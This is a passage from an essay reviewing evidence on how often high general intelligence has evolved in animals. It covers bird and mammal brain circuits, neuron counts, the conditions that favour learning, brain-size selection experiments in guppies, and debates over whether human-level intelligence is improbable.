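The third team, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that act as switches for genes, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. They trained separate deep-learning models on human, mouse and chicken data to identify a cell's type from its accessible DNA. They gave the human and mouse models the 100 most distinctive stretches from each type of chicken cell. The models matched the non-neuronal cells almost one to one and identified the broad classes of neuron, but the matches between individual types of excitatory neuron were looser.

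They also tested some chicken enhancers in living mice and found them active in the corresponding types of mouse cell, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Reveals How Brain Cells Evolved Over 320 Million Years*. Mouse cells can therefore still respond to some chicken enhancers, much as a fly can respond to a mouse's PAX6.

### Where the teams differ

All three teams found that inhibitory neurons had changed little, while excitatory neurons had changed a lot. They also agree on one unexpected match between neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex and neurons in the mesopallium, another part of the bird's DVR, but they disagree about what such matches mean.

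Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count two similar cell types as inherited from a common ancestor only if they also develop in the same way, and they place the matching mesopallial cells outside the main circuit. Zaremba and colleagues, who are readier to see common ancestry, propose that the mesopallium and the early-forming neurons of the mammalian cortex are the same inherited population, and that input neurons in part of the hyperpallium correspond to those in the middle layers of the neocortex. Hecker and colleagues conclude that the common ancestor probably had many of the gene-control programs, which birds and mammals then modified or put to new uses.

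Two papers also disagree about whether birds have an equivalent of intermediate progenitors, the dividing cells that greatly increase the number of neurons as the mammalian brain grows. Zaremba and colleagues found a clear equivalent in chicks and concluded that the common ancestor of birds and mammals had these cells. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent at the stages they studied. The papers share a senior author, Fernando García-Moreno, so the disagreement reflects different data and stages more than rival research groups.

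Other specialists also disagreed about the results. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that Puelles had been right, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. Parallel evolution fits the evidence best. Birds and mammals probably evolved much of the circuit separately, using inhibitory neurons and gene-control programs inherited from a common ancestor.

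These studies can show how much of the circuit birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor, but they don't directly settle how often high general ability evolved. All three teams studied chickens, which are not known for innovation, and geckos have similar circuits, so the circuit is evidently not enough to produce a raven's abilities. Even if birds and mammals had inherited the whole circuit, the later step to high general ability would still have happened separately in crows and apes.

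### Neurons in bird brains

A raven differs from a chicken partly in how many neurons it has. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, had about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. A raven's pallium has roughly 1.2 billion neurons. A blue-and-yellow macaw's has about 1.9 billion, slightly more than the cortex of a rhesus macaque, whose brain is several times heavier. This helps explain how jackdaws could match gorillas on the cylinder task.

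In *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size in birds*, Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and found that those with more neurons in the pallium tended to be more innovative. These species also tended to develop for longer after hatching, so the correlation does not show that extra neurons alone caused the innovation.

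Neuron counts suggest that birds and primates both gained ability by adding neurons to the pallium, though in birds the neurons stayed small and tightly packed. Crows and parrots are less independent of each other than they look, because songbirds, which include crows, are closely related to parrots, and the two groups may have inherited their dense brains from the same ancestor.

### From close relatives to octopuses

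The four primate groups are the least independent cases. Their last common ancestor lived only about 40 million years ago and already had a primate's brain, hands and forward-facing eyes. Four origins within this group are good evidence about what primates tend to evolve, but much weaker evidence about other animals. Toothed whales and elephants are more distantly related to primates, but all three inherited a neocortex from a common ancestor.

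The origins in birds and mammals are considerably more independent, since each group seems to have evolved much of its brain circuitry separately. But the two groups still share inhibitory neurons, a hippocampus, many gene-control programs, a backbone and a single large brain in the head.

Octopuses are by far the most independent case, since the ancestor they share with vertebrates was probably little more than a worm. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and Tosches says its intelligence evolved completely independently. Even so, the shared ancestor supplied both groups with nerve cells, the chemicals that carry signals between those cells, and many control genes.

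### One body plan or many

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell examines what such cases can prove, partly in response to a dispute between Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris. Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that life would turn out very differently if its history ran again, while Conway Morris cited hundreds of convergences as evidence that it would turn out much the same. Powell objects that many of these convergences happened in lineages with the same body plan. If that body plan was an accident, the convergences all depend on that accident. Gould's example was *Pikaia*, a small swimming relative of early vertebrates that was rare in its Cambrian community. If all such animals had died out, none of the vertebrate origins of high general ability would have happened.

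The argument is easier to see with the probability split in two:

P(high generality) = P(suitable body plan) × P(high generality | suitable body plan)

Eight vertebrate origins help estimate the second term. Finding more clever birds and monkeys would teach researchers almost nothing further about the first, because vertebrates are a single example of a suitable body plan. Animals fall into roughly 35 phyla, or major body plans. If vertebrates and cephalopods are the only two successes, the share is about 6%, with a standard 95% interval of 0.7% to 19%. This is only a rough illustration, since many phyla consist of tiny or immobile animals that hardly count as trials.

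Powell gives much more weight to similarities between distant groups, such as vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. He thinks these similarities support the idea that complex cognition can evolve repeatedly, and he does not conclude that minds are a fluke.

Others find the evidence from vertebrates more encouraging, because if birds and mammals reached similar circuits by different routes, perhaps only a few designs work well. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest that a circuit's function limits how much it can vary. Their computer model of growing networks produced similar activity for chicks and mice, even though the order of assembly differed. The model is modest support, because its connections were random and the researchers could choose how strong to make them.

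The reply also fails to show that evolution often produces intelligent brains. A small number of workable designs would explain only why those brains resemble one another. Tosches limits her version of the claim to vertebrates, and the octopus suggests that very different designs are possible.

The number of separate trials therefore depends on how much shared inheritance one ignores. The table starts from the nine lineages classified as having high general ability, and the classification is based on measurement for five of them.

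| What two cases must have to count separately | All lineages | Measured lineages only |
|---|---|---|
| A last common ancestor without high general ability | 9 | 5 |
| Pallial circuits, or other complex brain circuits, that evolved largely separately | 3 | 2 |
| Complex brains that evolved separately | 2 | 1 |

The top row is a reasonable basis for estimating how often vertebrates with a good-sized pallium become highly general, if the closely related primates are given somewhat less weight. The bottom row is more appropriate for life in general, but its second trial depends entirely on cephalopods, whose abilities researchers know mainly from single-task experiments. Giving octopuses a thorough battery of tests would do more to answer this broader question than finding another intelligent monkey species.

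## Which conditions favour general ability, and whether they suffice

Most lineages that can learn have stayed modest learners for hundreds of millions of years. The most likely reason is that learning takes time and brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*. An inborn rule that is right often enough saves much of that time and energy.

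### When learning pays

Suppose an animal keeps facing the same kind of decision, such as whether a fruit is safe to eat. A fixed rule gets a share q of these decisions right, and each right decision is worth b. A learner gets a share a right, but pays an average cost of c per decision for its brain and its learning time. The rule earns qb and the learner earns ab − c, so natural selection favours the learner when

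(a − q)b > c

Let b be 10, a be 0.9 and c be 2. If the rule is right 80% of the time, it earns 8 and the learner earns 7, so the learner does worse even though it makes half as many mistakes. If the rule is right only 50% of the time, it earns 5 and the learner does better. They earn the same when the rule is right 70% of the time.

General ability can be worthwhile even when learning one kind of problem isn't, because one brain can serve several kinds. Suppose an animal faces three kinds of problem, and a fixed rule is right 80% of the time on each. Learning gains 1 unit over the rule on each kind but uses up 2 units, so it isn't worthwhile for one kind alone. If the same brain can learn all three, the total gain is 3 units and learning beats the fixed rule. This works only if handling more kinds of problem uses up little extra. An animal with one problem that matters far more than the others,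 like the nutcracker with its seeds, may do better with brain tissue devoted to that problem.

Biologists have proposed six main conditions that could favour learning: changeable environments, food that is hard to extract, social life, long life with parental care, spare energy, and learning from others.

### Changeable environments and difficult food

A changeable environment lowers q, because a rule that worked last year may fail this year. But change favours learning only if it comes at the right speed. If it takes thousands of generations, natural selection can update the rule. If it comes faster than an animal can learn, a falls too. With a at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the learner in the example gains only 1 and loses again.

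*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* attributes the growth of brains in many mammal lineages over the past 66 million years to increasingly variable environments. Much else changed over that time, so this is weak evidence. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a more direct test in a South African semi-desert, where mice must survive a dry summer with little food before they can breed. The researchers tested 143 mice and recorded which were still alive in mid-July. Survivors were better at solving problems and at going round a transparent barrier to reach food, and surviving males were also better at reversing a learned choice. A composite score for general intelligence did not explain survival. The changeable habitat therefore seems to have favoured particular skills rather than the general ability that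 the hypothesis predicts.

Food that is hard to extract makes b large and q small. A nut is worth a lot, but only to an animal that can open it. Researchers often test this idea with a rough substitute, comparing primates that eat leaves with those that eat fruit and other richer foods. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* estimates that a switch to leaves shrinks the brain, relative to body size, by 36% or almost 50% over the time span of the primate family tree, depending on the mating system. The uncertainty is large, and for the 36% estimate it exceeds the effect itself. A leaf diet also supplies less energy, so it could limit brain size even if finding leaves took as much thought as finding fruit.

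### Social life, long life and learning from others

Other animals are a difficult part of the environment because they learn too. A fixed rule for dealing with a rival stops working once the rival adapts to it. This argument is one version of the social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar developed to explain large brains in primates. The hypothesis fits the primate data fairly well. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) cites correlations of 0.48 to 0.61 between group size and relative neocortex size in primates.

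The pattern is much less regular in other animals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting results. Among whales and dolphins, species with mid-sized groups have the largest brains. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains and more neurons than social ones, although body size complicates the comparison. In carnivores, a link between brain growth and social life seems to come entirely from the dog family. A recent meta-analysis found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall, but most of its data came from primates, other mammals and birds.

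A long life helps because an animal can learn a skill once and benefit for years. In the first example, where the rule is right 80% of the time, suppose the learner gains 1 every year but loses 2 only once, while learning in youth. It breaks even after two years and is 8 ahead after ten. Parents make this easier by feeding their young while the young are still making mistakes. Learning from others could lower c further, since copying a skill usually takes less time than inventing it.

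Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017), in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, tested several of these ideas together. They used databases covering 184 primate species to compare the number of published reports of social learning with brain size, group size and lifespan, allowing for research effort and for how closely the species were related. They concluded that large brains and heavy reliance on social learning had evolved together with sociality and long lives. The table gives some of the results from their 2019 *Correction*, which fixed the body-mass data. Their method produces many estimates of each link, and the last column shows how many had the opposite sign to the average.

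| Link, allowing for body mass | Species | Estimates on the other side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning and brain volume | 150 | 12.7% |
| Social learning and lifespan | 117 | 0.5% |
| Brain volume and lifespan | 112 | 17.3% |
| Brain volume and group size | 151 | 9.5% |
| Brain volume and length of juvenile period | 98 | 0.1% |

Only the links with percentages near zero have good support. Primates that live longer seem to learn more from one another, and primates with larger brains take longer to grow up. But the link between social learning and a long juvenile period was negative, which is hard to explain if young primates use the extra years mainly to learn from others. The link between brain volume and group size also depends on which other variables the analysis includes. When Street and colleagues added lifespan, which reduced the sample to 106 species, the percentage for group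 size fell from 9.5% to about 2%.

Comparing closely related species leaves fewer other differences to account for. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (Whitehead, Laland and colleagues, 2019) reports that Sumatran orangutans have more traditions than Bornean ones, have brains 2% to 10% larger, and did better in tests in similar captive environments. This is only one comparison, however, and the differences could have started with food, climate or chance.

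*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises a different objection. Group living and big brains both have disadvantages, and it is not obvious why animals would accept them just to exchange information. In baboons, how well a female forages at one year old, around the time of weaning, predicts her lifetime reproductive success. This suggests that the most important foraging skills develop before the years when she could learn most from the wider group.

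### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species cannot show what would happen if brains grew and nothing else changed. Researchers came closer to testing this by breeding guppies for brain size. They began with three stocks of 75 pairs. Since they could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, they let each pair breed first and then kept the offspring of parents with unusually large or small brains for their body length. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. By the fifth, they differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons.

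In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013), large-brained females did better on a learning task involving numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer young. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks and did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

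These experiments are the best evidence that extra brain tissue can improve learning while reducing growth and reproduction, but they are weaker evidence about general ability. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed whether the first learning test showed better learning at all, and Kotrschal and colleagues published a reply. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a later experiment in which 96 females faced repeated reversals of a learned choice. Brain size did not predict how they handled the reversals. Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that brains and guts compete for energy, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the results to other species and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice.

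*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes the guppies' rapid response to selection on brain size as a sign that they already carried the necessary genetic variation. If so, wild guppies' brains probably stayed small because the disadvantages of a larger brain outweighed the benefits, not because useful mutations were lacking.

### Two models of brain evolution

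Mathematical models can show whether a proposed cause would work if its assumptions were true. Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten small-brained individuals who could acquire useful knowledge alone or from others. An individual with no knowledge and a brain of size b had a b²/10,000 risk of death, which is 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge reduced this risk, but brain size limited how much an individual could hold.

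The researchers varied how accurately knowledge passed between individuals, how well individuals learned alone, how much knowledge improved survival, and how much the most knowledgeable individuals dominated reproduction. Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations. Under most settings, individuals ended up learning mainly on their own. Social learning took over only where copying was accurate and there was enough knowledge to copy. An even narrower range of settings led to the runaway growth of culture seen in humans.

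In populations of social learners, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.42 in populations that learned mainly alone. The correlation between brain size and social learning was 0.72 among the social learners and −0.23 among the others. These differences might explain why group size predicts brain size in primates but not in many other animals. The proportion of simulations that ended in social learning doesn't indicate how common it is in nature, because it depends on which settings the researchers chose.

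González-Forero and Gardner built a second model in 2018 to reproduce the size of human brains in kilograms. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a later version. In it, females divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body, and the energy needed to maintain each tissue is based on measurements of real tissue. A female gets energy by using her skills on four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with a partner, competing with another individual, and joining a partner to compete with another pair.

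Human-sized brains and bodies evolved when about 60% of challenges pitted an individual against nature, 30% involved cooperation and 10% were between groups. Cooperation alone tended to produce smaller brains, because a female could rely on her partner's skills. Difficult surroundings were not enough either. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* finds that brains grew when the share of challenges against nature rose and further learning remained useful. If each new skill adds much less than the one before, a large brain soon stops being worthwhile. Accumulated culture could prevent this by giving individuals more to learn.

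In the later version, large brains are a by-product of selection for fertility. The model assumes that survival doesn't depend on skill and that fertility depends directly only on the number of mature egg follicles, so selection couldn't act directly on the brain.

The two models give different weight to social life, but in both, brains grow only while more knowledge still brings a benefit. Both also treat knowledge or skill as a single quantity, so neither can distinguish an animal that knows a lot about one thing from one that can solve many kinds of problem.

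### Why studies of brain size disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses of primate brains. Social life and cognition tended to correlate with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet, lifespan and the pace of development tended to correlate with brain size relative to the body. Researchers can therefore link primate brain size to social life or to ecology, depending on which measure they use, without making a mistake.

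Measures of social life are just as inconsistent. Living in a pair that raises young together for years may be more mentally demanding than living in a herd of a thousand animals that ignore one another. Some studies of birds find larger brains in species that forage in pairs or small groups, but others find no effect. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size* warns that such categories may miss the information that animals have to handle.

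Even a reliable correlation would not show whether the conditions or the large brains came first. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that large brains might have evolved for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups or more changeable places. Brain size is also an imperfect guide to ability, since jackdaws matched gorillas on the cylinder task.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

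If the six conditions were sufficient for high general ability, nearly every lineage that met them would have it, and if they were necessary, no lineage without them would. The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of animal, chosen to show that an animal can meet some of the conditions and not others.

| Animals | Hard-to-get food | Rich social life | Long life and care | Changeable surroundings | General ability |
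|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Mandrills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not high in Reader's count |
| Naked mole-rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of high ability |
| Striped mice | Partly | Varies | No | Yes | No sign of high ability |
| Octopuses | Yes | No | No | Yes | Considerable |

Mandrills are the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that these conditions suffice for general ability. They live in large groups, raise their young slowly and eat many kinds of food, including hard seeds, but they did not score high, unlike their close relatives, baboons and macaques. Observers may have missed some of their cleverer behaviour because they live in dense forest, but at present mandrills seem to have met most of the conditions without developing the expected general ability.

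Naked mole-rats can live for more than 30 years, care for young cooperatively and dig for buried tubers, yet they did not become intelligent. A reasonable explanation is that their tunnels are unusually stable, so a fixed rule may work well enough there. This suggests that the conditions favouring general ability have to occur together. However, someone can always find an explanation of this kind once the outcome is known.

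Octopuses are the best evidence that some of the conditions are unnecessary. Most live for only a year or two, largely alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so they have little chance to learn from parents or companions. Yet some octopuses use tools, solve problems and play, although most of the evidence comes from single tasks.

Basava and colleagues looked for factors associated with large brains in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They read 3,933 papers and found usable brain data for 79 species. They registered their predictions before the analysis, basing them on the part of Muthukrishna's model that covers animals that learn mainly alone. As predicted, species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water. This relationship was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Species in shallower water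 also tended to have larger brains. Social species had slightly smaller brains on average, but the data were also consistent with no difference.

The seafloor has more kinds of prey and more hiding places than open water, and shallow water generally offers more energy. Octopuses may therefore have gained enough from learning on their own to make up for the energy their brains use, despite their short lives. But animals on the seafloor also face different predators, and Basava and colleagues do not claim that the habitat caused the larger brains. They measured brain size, not ability. Still, their results make it hard to treat social life as a universal requirement for large brains.

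### Conditions inferred from the successes

Biologists drew up much of the list of conditions by looking at animals already known for intelligence, especially primates. This makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a requirement. Suppose 20 traits each occur in half of all lineages, and none affects intelligence. The chance that three independent lineages all have a given trait is one in eight, so on average all three would share 2.5 of the 20 traits. With nine independent lineages, the average would be only 0.04. The nine lineages with a claim to high general ability share too much inheritance to count as independent, so the risk of coincidence is closer to that with three lineages.

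The primate evidence is circular in a second way. Reader and colleagues counted extractive foraging and social learning among the five behaviours in their measure of general intelligence. Primates that get at hidden food or learn from one another score higher by definition, so their higher scores are not evidence that either habit made them intelligent.

A fair test would define each condition in advance and have lineages scored for it by people who do not know how those lineages performed on cognitive tests. It would also have to include lineages that meet the conditions but did not develop high general ability. Researchers have studied crows and chimpanzees much more closely than long-lived social animals with no reputation for cleverness. Until they test more of those animals, nobody can say what share of lineages that meet the conditions develop high general ability.

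### Costs that rise with intelligence

The conditions might also be insufficient because each increase in intelligence burdens an animal more than the last. Suppose each unit of ability gives an animal a benefit of 12, but x units impose a total burden of x². The net gain is 12x − x², which reaches its maximum of 36 at six units and falls to zero at twelve. A lineage that reaches six will stay there even if mutations for greater ability keep appearing. If a richer habitat doubled the benefit of each unit, the best level would double to twelve.

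*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* proposes that the rising costs are partly social and emotional, and that they come from the same complexity that intelligence requires. Capuchins, for example, have complicated social lives and can get food that most other animals cannot, but they spend a great deal of time on unproductive social activities, and their main cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Successful foraging can also use up the food that made intelligence worthwhile. On some islands in Thailand, long-tailed macaques open shellfish with stone tools so efficiently that the shellfish have become scarcer and smaller. If this continues, the tools may stop being useful.

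Neither example shows that intelligence lowered the number of surviving offspring. Animals with no special reputation for intelligence, such as meerkats, also kill many of their own kind. Capuchins reached high general ability despite the fighting, so such harm more plausibly explains why clever lineages stop advancing than why most lineages never become clever. Energy use and slow growth are better-supported explanations for why most never do, partly because the guppy experiments measured them.

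A lineage could also stop at a modest level of general ability because more would bring too little benefit, even if the drawbacks never grew. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring benefits and drawbacks separately. Researchers could breed animals for several levels of brain size, test them on many unrelated problems, and count their surviving young in both stable and changeable surroundings.

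## Why human-level intelligence appeared only once

Nine lineages arguably have high general ability, but only one developed language, cumulative culture and advanced technology. Human-level intelligence is therefore an evolutionary singularity, a trait known to have evolved only once. Biologists and astronomers have argued since the 1960s about whether this means it is very unlikely to evolve.

### Biologists against astronomers

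The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) that humans, like every species, resulted from a long series of particular events. No extinct species has ever evolved again, so he saw no reason to expect anything like us on other planets.

The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to this kind of argument in a 1995 exchange with the biologist Ernst Mayr, which *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes at length. Sagan was looking for any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope, not for humans in particular, and he thought that many unlikely routes could add up to a substantial chance. The arithmetic supports this if there are enough routes. If there are 1,000 independent routes, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success on a given planet, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With only ten such routes, it is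 1%. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so neither Simpson's argument nor Sagan's establishes whether such creatures are rare or common.

Sagan claimed that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Mayr replied that bacteria, single-celled organisms, fungi and plants never became intelligent. Among more than 28 animal phyla, he thought intelligence had evolved only in the chordates, which include the vertebrates, and perhaps in the cephalopods. Within the chordates, he said, only one small group of primates had reached high intelligence. Sagan objected that microbes did become intelligent, because some of them were our ancestors. Lineweaver replies that the ancestors of today's microbes kept evolving for up to 3 billion years after splitting from our ancestors, without becoming intelligent.

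Mayr's count is good evidence against the view that intelligence is always an advantage. It is much weaker evidence about animals that already have large brains, because it includes organisms such as bacteria, which have no neurons and were never close to human-level intelligence. Later tests of crows also cast doubt on his claim about primates if it refers to high general ability, though the claim still holds for human-level intelligence.

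Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris disagreed about how repeatable evolution is and drew opposite conclusions about humans. In *Wonderful Life*, Gould called evolution "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable", as quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*.

In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), Conway Morris argued that life might be very rare, but that once complex life existed, something like us was almost bound to follow. One of his many examples of convergence is the sabre-toothed hunter, which evolved among relatives of the marsupials as well as among cats.

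Conway Morris's argument is weakest where it moves from single traits to a combination of them. Suppose human-level intelligence needs five ingredients, such as tool use and social learning, and each occurs in 10% of lineages. If they occur independently, all five come together in one lineage in 100,000. If they tend to occur together, the combination is much more common. Reader and colleagues found strong correlations among five clever behaviours in primates, which suggests that the ingredients do tend to occur together. This helps Conway Morris's case, but the evidence still falls far short of showing that human-level intelligence was inevitable.

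### Brains, noses and continents

Astronomers who side with Sagan often point to fossils. The palaeontologist Harry Jerison divided the brain size of extinct and living vertebrates by the size expected for their bodies, a ratio called the encephalization quotient (EQ). On a plot of the last 200 million years, the highest EQs rise towards the human value.

Lineweaver objects that anyone who traces a species' most extreme trait back in time will find that it rose. A plot of nose length, for example, would show a rise leading to elephants. He therefore discounts the rise in the human line. He points out that most other lineages on Jerison's plot stayed level after they split from the human line. The exceptions were birds, dolphins, and a group of hoofed animals and carnivores, and he attributes their rises to genetic machinery that they all inherited.

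Shared machinery can explain why dolphins were able to evolve large brains, but not why they did so when thousands of other mammals with much the same machinery did not. Mussini (2023) adds in *Children of time* that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably had no brain, so shared brain structure cannot be the whole reason that intelligence keeps appearing.

In *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes*, an interview with Mullen (2008), Lineweaver describes his most direct test, which uses continental drift. If intelligence is useful everywhere, land animals should evolve towards it wherever they live. South America, Australia, Madagascar, New Zealand and India each spent tens of millions of years cut off from other land, so each was a separate experiment. Human brains outgrew those of other apes in only 2 to 3 million years. The isolated lands had 10 to 30 times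 as long, and South America had about 100 million years. In Lineweaver's view, none of them produced anything more human-like than what it started with. Humans could not have prevented this, since none lived there for almost all of that time.

His claim that nothing became more human-like is too strong. Mussini reports that the ancestor of South America's monkeys probably had a brain about as large relative to its body as a tarsier's. Tarsiers are small, solitary primates that use no tools. Capuchins and spider monkeys later evolved relative brain sizes in the range of most apes. New Zealand has the kea, a parrot that can use sticks to set off baited traps, and New Caledonia has crows that make tools. These isolated places produced animals with considerable general ability, though none at human level.

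Lineweaver also compares how long brain growth took with how long it took to begin, which are different things. The growth took 2 to 3 million years once it was under way, in an ape that already had hands and a large brain. Such growth can be that fast even if it rarely begins.

Suppose the isolated continents have had a combined 300 million years of isolation, and human-level intelligence arises on average once every W million years on each. The chance that it arises on none of them is then exp(−300/W), which is practically zero if W is 10, 5% if W is 100, and 37% if W is 300. Its absence there is therefore strong evidence against the idea that animals quickly reach human-level intelligence wherever they live, but we can't use it to distinguish an average wait of 300 million years from one of 30 billion.

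In 2017 the astronomers Lineweaver and McIntyre described a comparison of geological dates for the break-up of continents with dates from animal DNA. The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space* reports that the two sets of dates agreed, which confirmed how long the continents had been isolated. The astronomers had not yet measured how fast animals on each continent had moved towards an "intelligence niche", the part of the argument that most needs data.

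### Three ways to get a single success

Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives three possible explanations for a trait with only one known origin: the trait may be improbable, the first lineage to evolve it may have blocked the others, or several lineages may have evolved it and all but one died out without leaving a trace.

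*Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) provides the main evidence that some innovations look unique only because traces of their repeats were lost. It compares 23 innovations that biologists considered unique, including the genetic code, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, most of those considered unique were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones came much later. The loss of evidence over time would explain this difference in age, while improbability alone gives no obvious reason for it.

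Vermeij also looked at how easily one instance of a repeated innovation could vanish. For example, a tooth on the edge of the shell, used to attack prey, has evolved many times in marine snails. Among groups with a fossil record that had evolved such an innovation fairly recently, 50% to 75% contained five species or fewer, so few that the group could easily die out.

A trait that evolved several times can look unique today if all but one of the groups that had it died out. Suppose a trait evolves four times, and each group with it has a 10% chance of surviving to the present. The chance that exactly one group survives is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29%, and the chance that at least one survives is 34%. So in about 85% of the cases where the trait survives at all, it would seem to have evolved only once.

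The amoeba *Paulinella* shows that an evolutionary event long thought to be unique can turn out to have happened twice. Plants and most algae capture light with structures descended from a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* took in a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, and it now supplies that bacterium's descendants with proteins, a hallmark of a true cell part. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if these three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

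The use of light for energy is a well-studied example of blocking. Organisms evolved this ability at least twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a simpler pigment called retinal. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models how much energy each system yields. Chlorophyll systems did better in dim light and retinal systems in bright light, with the crossover at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight. A third system would probably start out less efficient than both and lose to one or the other at any brightness. The model is not evidence that a third system ever appeared.

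### Applying them to humans

Lost traces are a poor explanation for human uniqueness. Vermeij's pattern depends on innovations being very old, and language is the one exception among his unique innovations because it is recent. He still thinks language is such a good idea that it would appear again if life started over, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. His fossil evidence does not support that view, though it may be true.

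Mills and colleagues suggest that the remains of a much older civilisation might be missing or hard to recognise after tens of millions of years. Mussini looked instead for animals that could have been its ancestors. A whole series of increasingly intelligent ancestors is less likely to be missing from the fossil record than a single species. Troodontids, a group of small dinosaurs, had the largest brains for their size of any dinosaurs except birds, but were only about level with ostriches and chickens. Mammals' brains began to grow relative to their bodies about 10 million years after the large dinosaurs died out.

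Blocking by humans can explain only why no other species has reached human-level intelligence since humans appeared. It can't explain why none did in the hundreds of millions of years before that, and it isn't needed to explain the time since. Suppose some lineage reaches human level every 10 million years on average. The chance that another would do so in the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed is 1 − exp(−0.03), or 3%. The first such species would therefore probably be alone at this stage, so its being alone is weak evidence about how often others will follow.

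The remaining explanation is that human-level intelligence is unlikely to evolve, either because the necessary mutations are rare or because natural selection seldom favours them. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* argues that selection is the cause, because the physical changes behind the human brain look ordinary and seem possible in other animals. Mills and colleagues prefer to explain the late arrival of humans by changes in the planet's environment, which would make our evolution less improbable than it looks.

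### Neanderthals and other extinct relatives

Our close extinct relatives come closest to being a second case of human-level intelligence. Neanderthals separated from the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* more than 430,000 years ago and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Their brains, like ours, could exceed 1,400 cubic centimetres. Mussini lists evidence that they used fire, made tools from several parts, wore ornaments and perhaps carved decorative patterns. Some evidence also suggests that they had cumulative culture. Nobody knows whether they had language like ours.

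Building a radio telescope is an unfair test of Neanderthals' intelligence, because *Homo sapiens* would have failed it for more than 99.9% of its history, until the 1930s. Mussini makes a better comparison, using the two species' tools and symbols. Until *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, its tools and symbols were not fundamentally different from those of Neanderthals, and pictures of animals and people became widespread only around 40,000 years ago.

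Even if Neanderthals had human-level intelligence, they would hardly count as a second trial. If their lineage split from ours 600,000 years ago, the two had shared more than 90% of their history since the split from chimpanzees. Their common ancestor walked upright, made stone tools and had a brain much larger than an ape's. The two populations also interbred when they met again, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

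Some of the final steps to human-level intelligence may have happened independently, since brains grew in parallel in several populations of early humans on different continents. But close relatives are more likely to repeat each other's evolution. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports a finding by Conte and colleagues that the longer ago two groups split, the less often they evolve the same trait through the same genetic changes. Neanderthals can therefore help estimate the chance of reaching human level from an early human with a large brain, but they help little with the chance of reaching it from a chimpanzee, let alone a crow.

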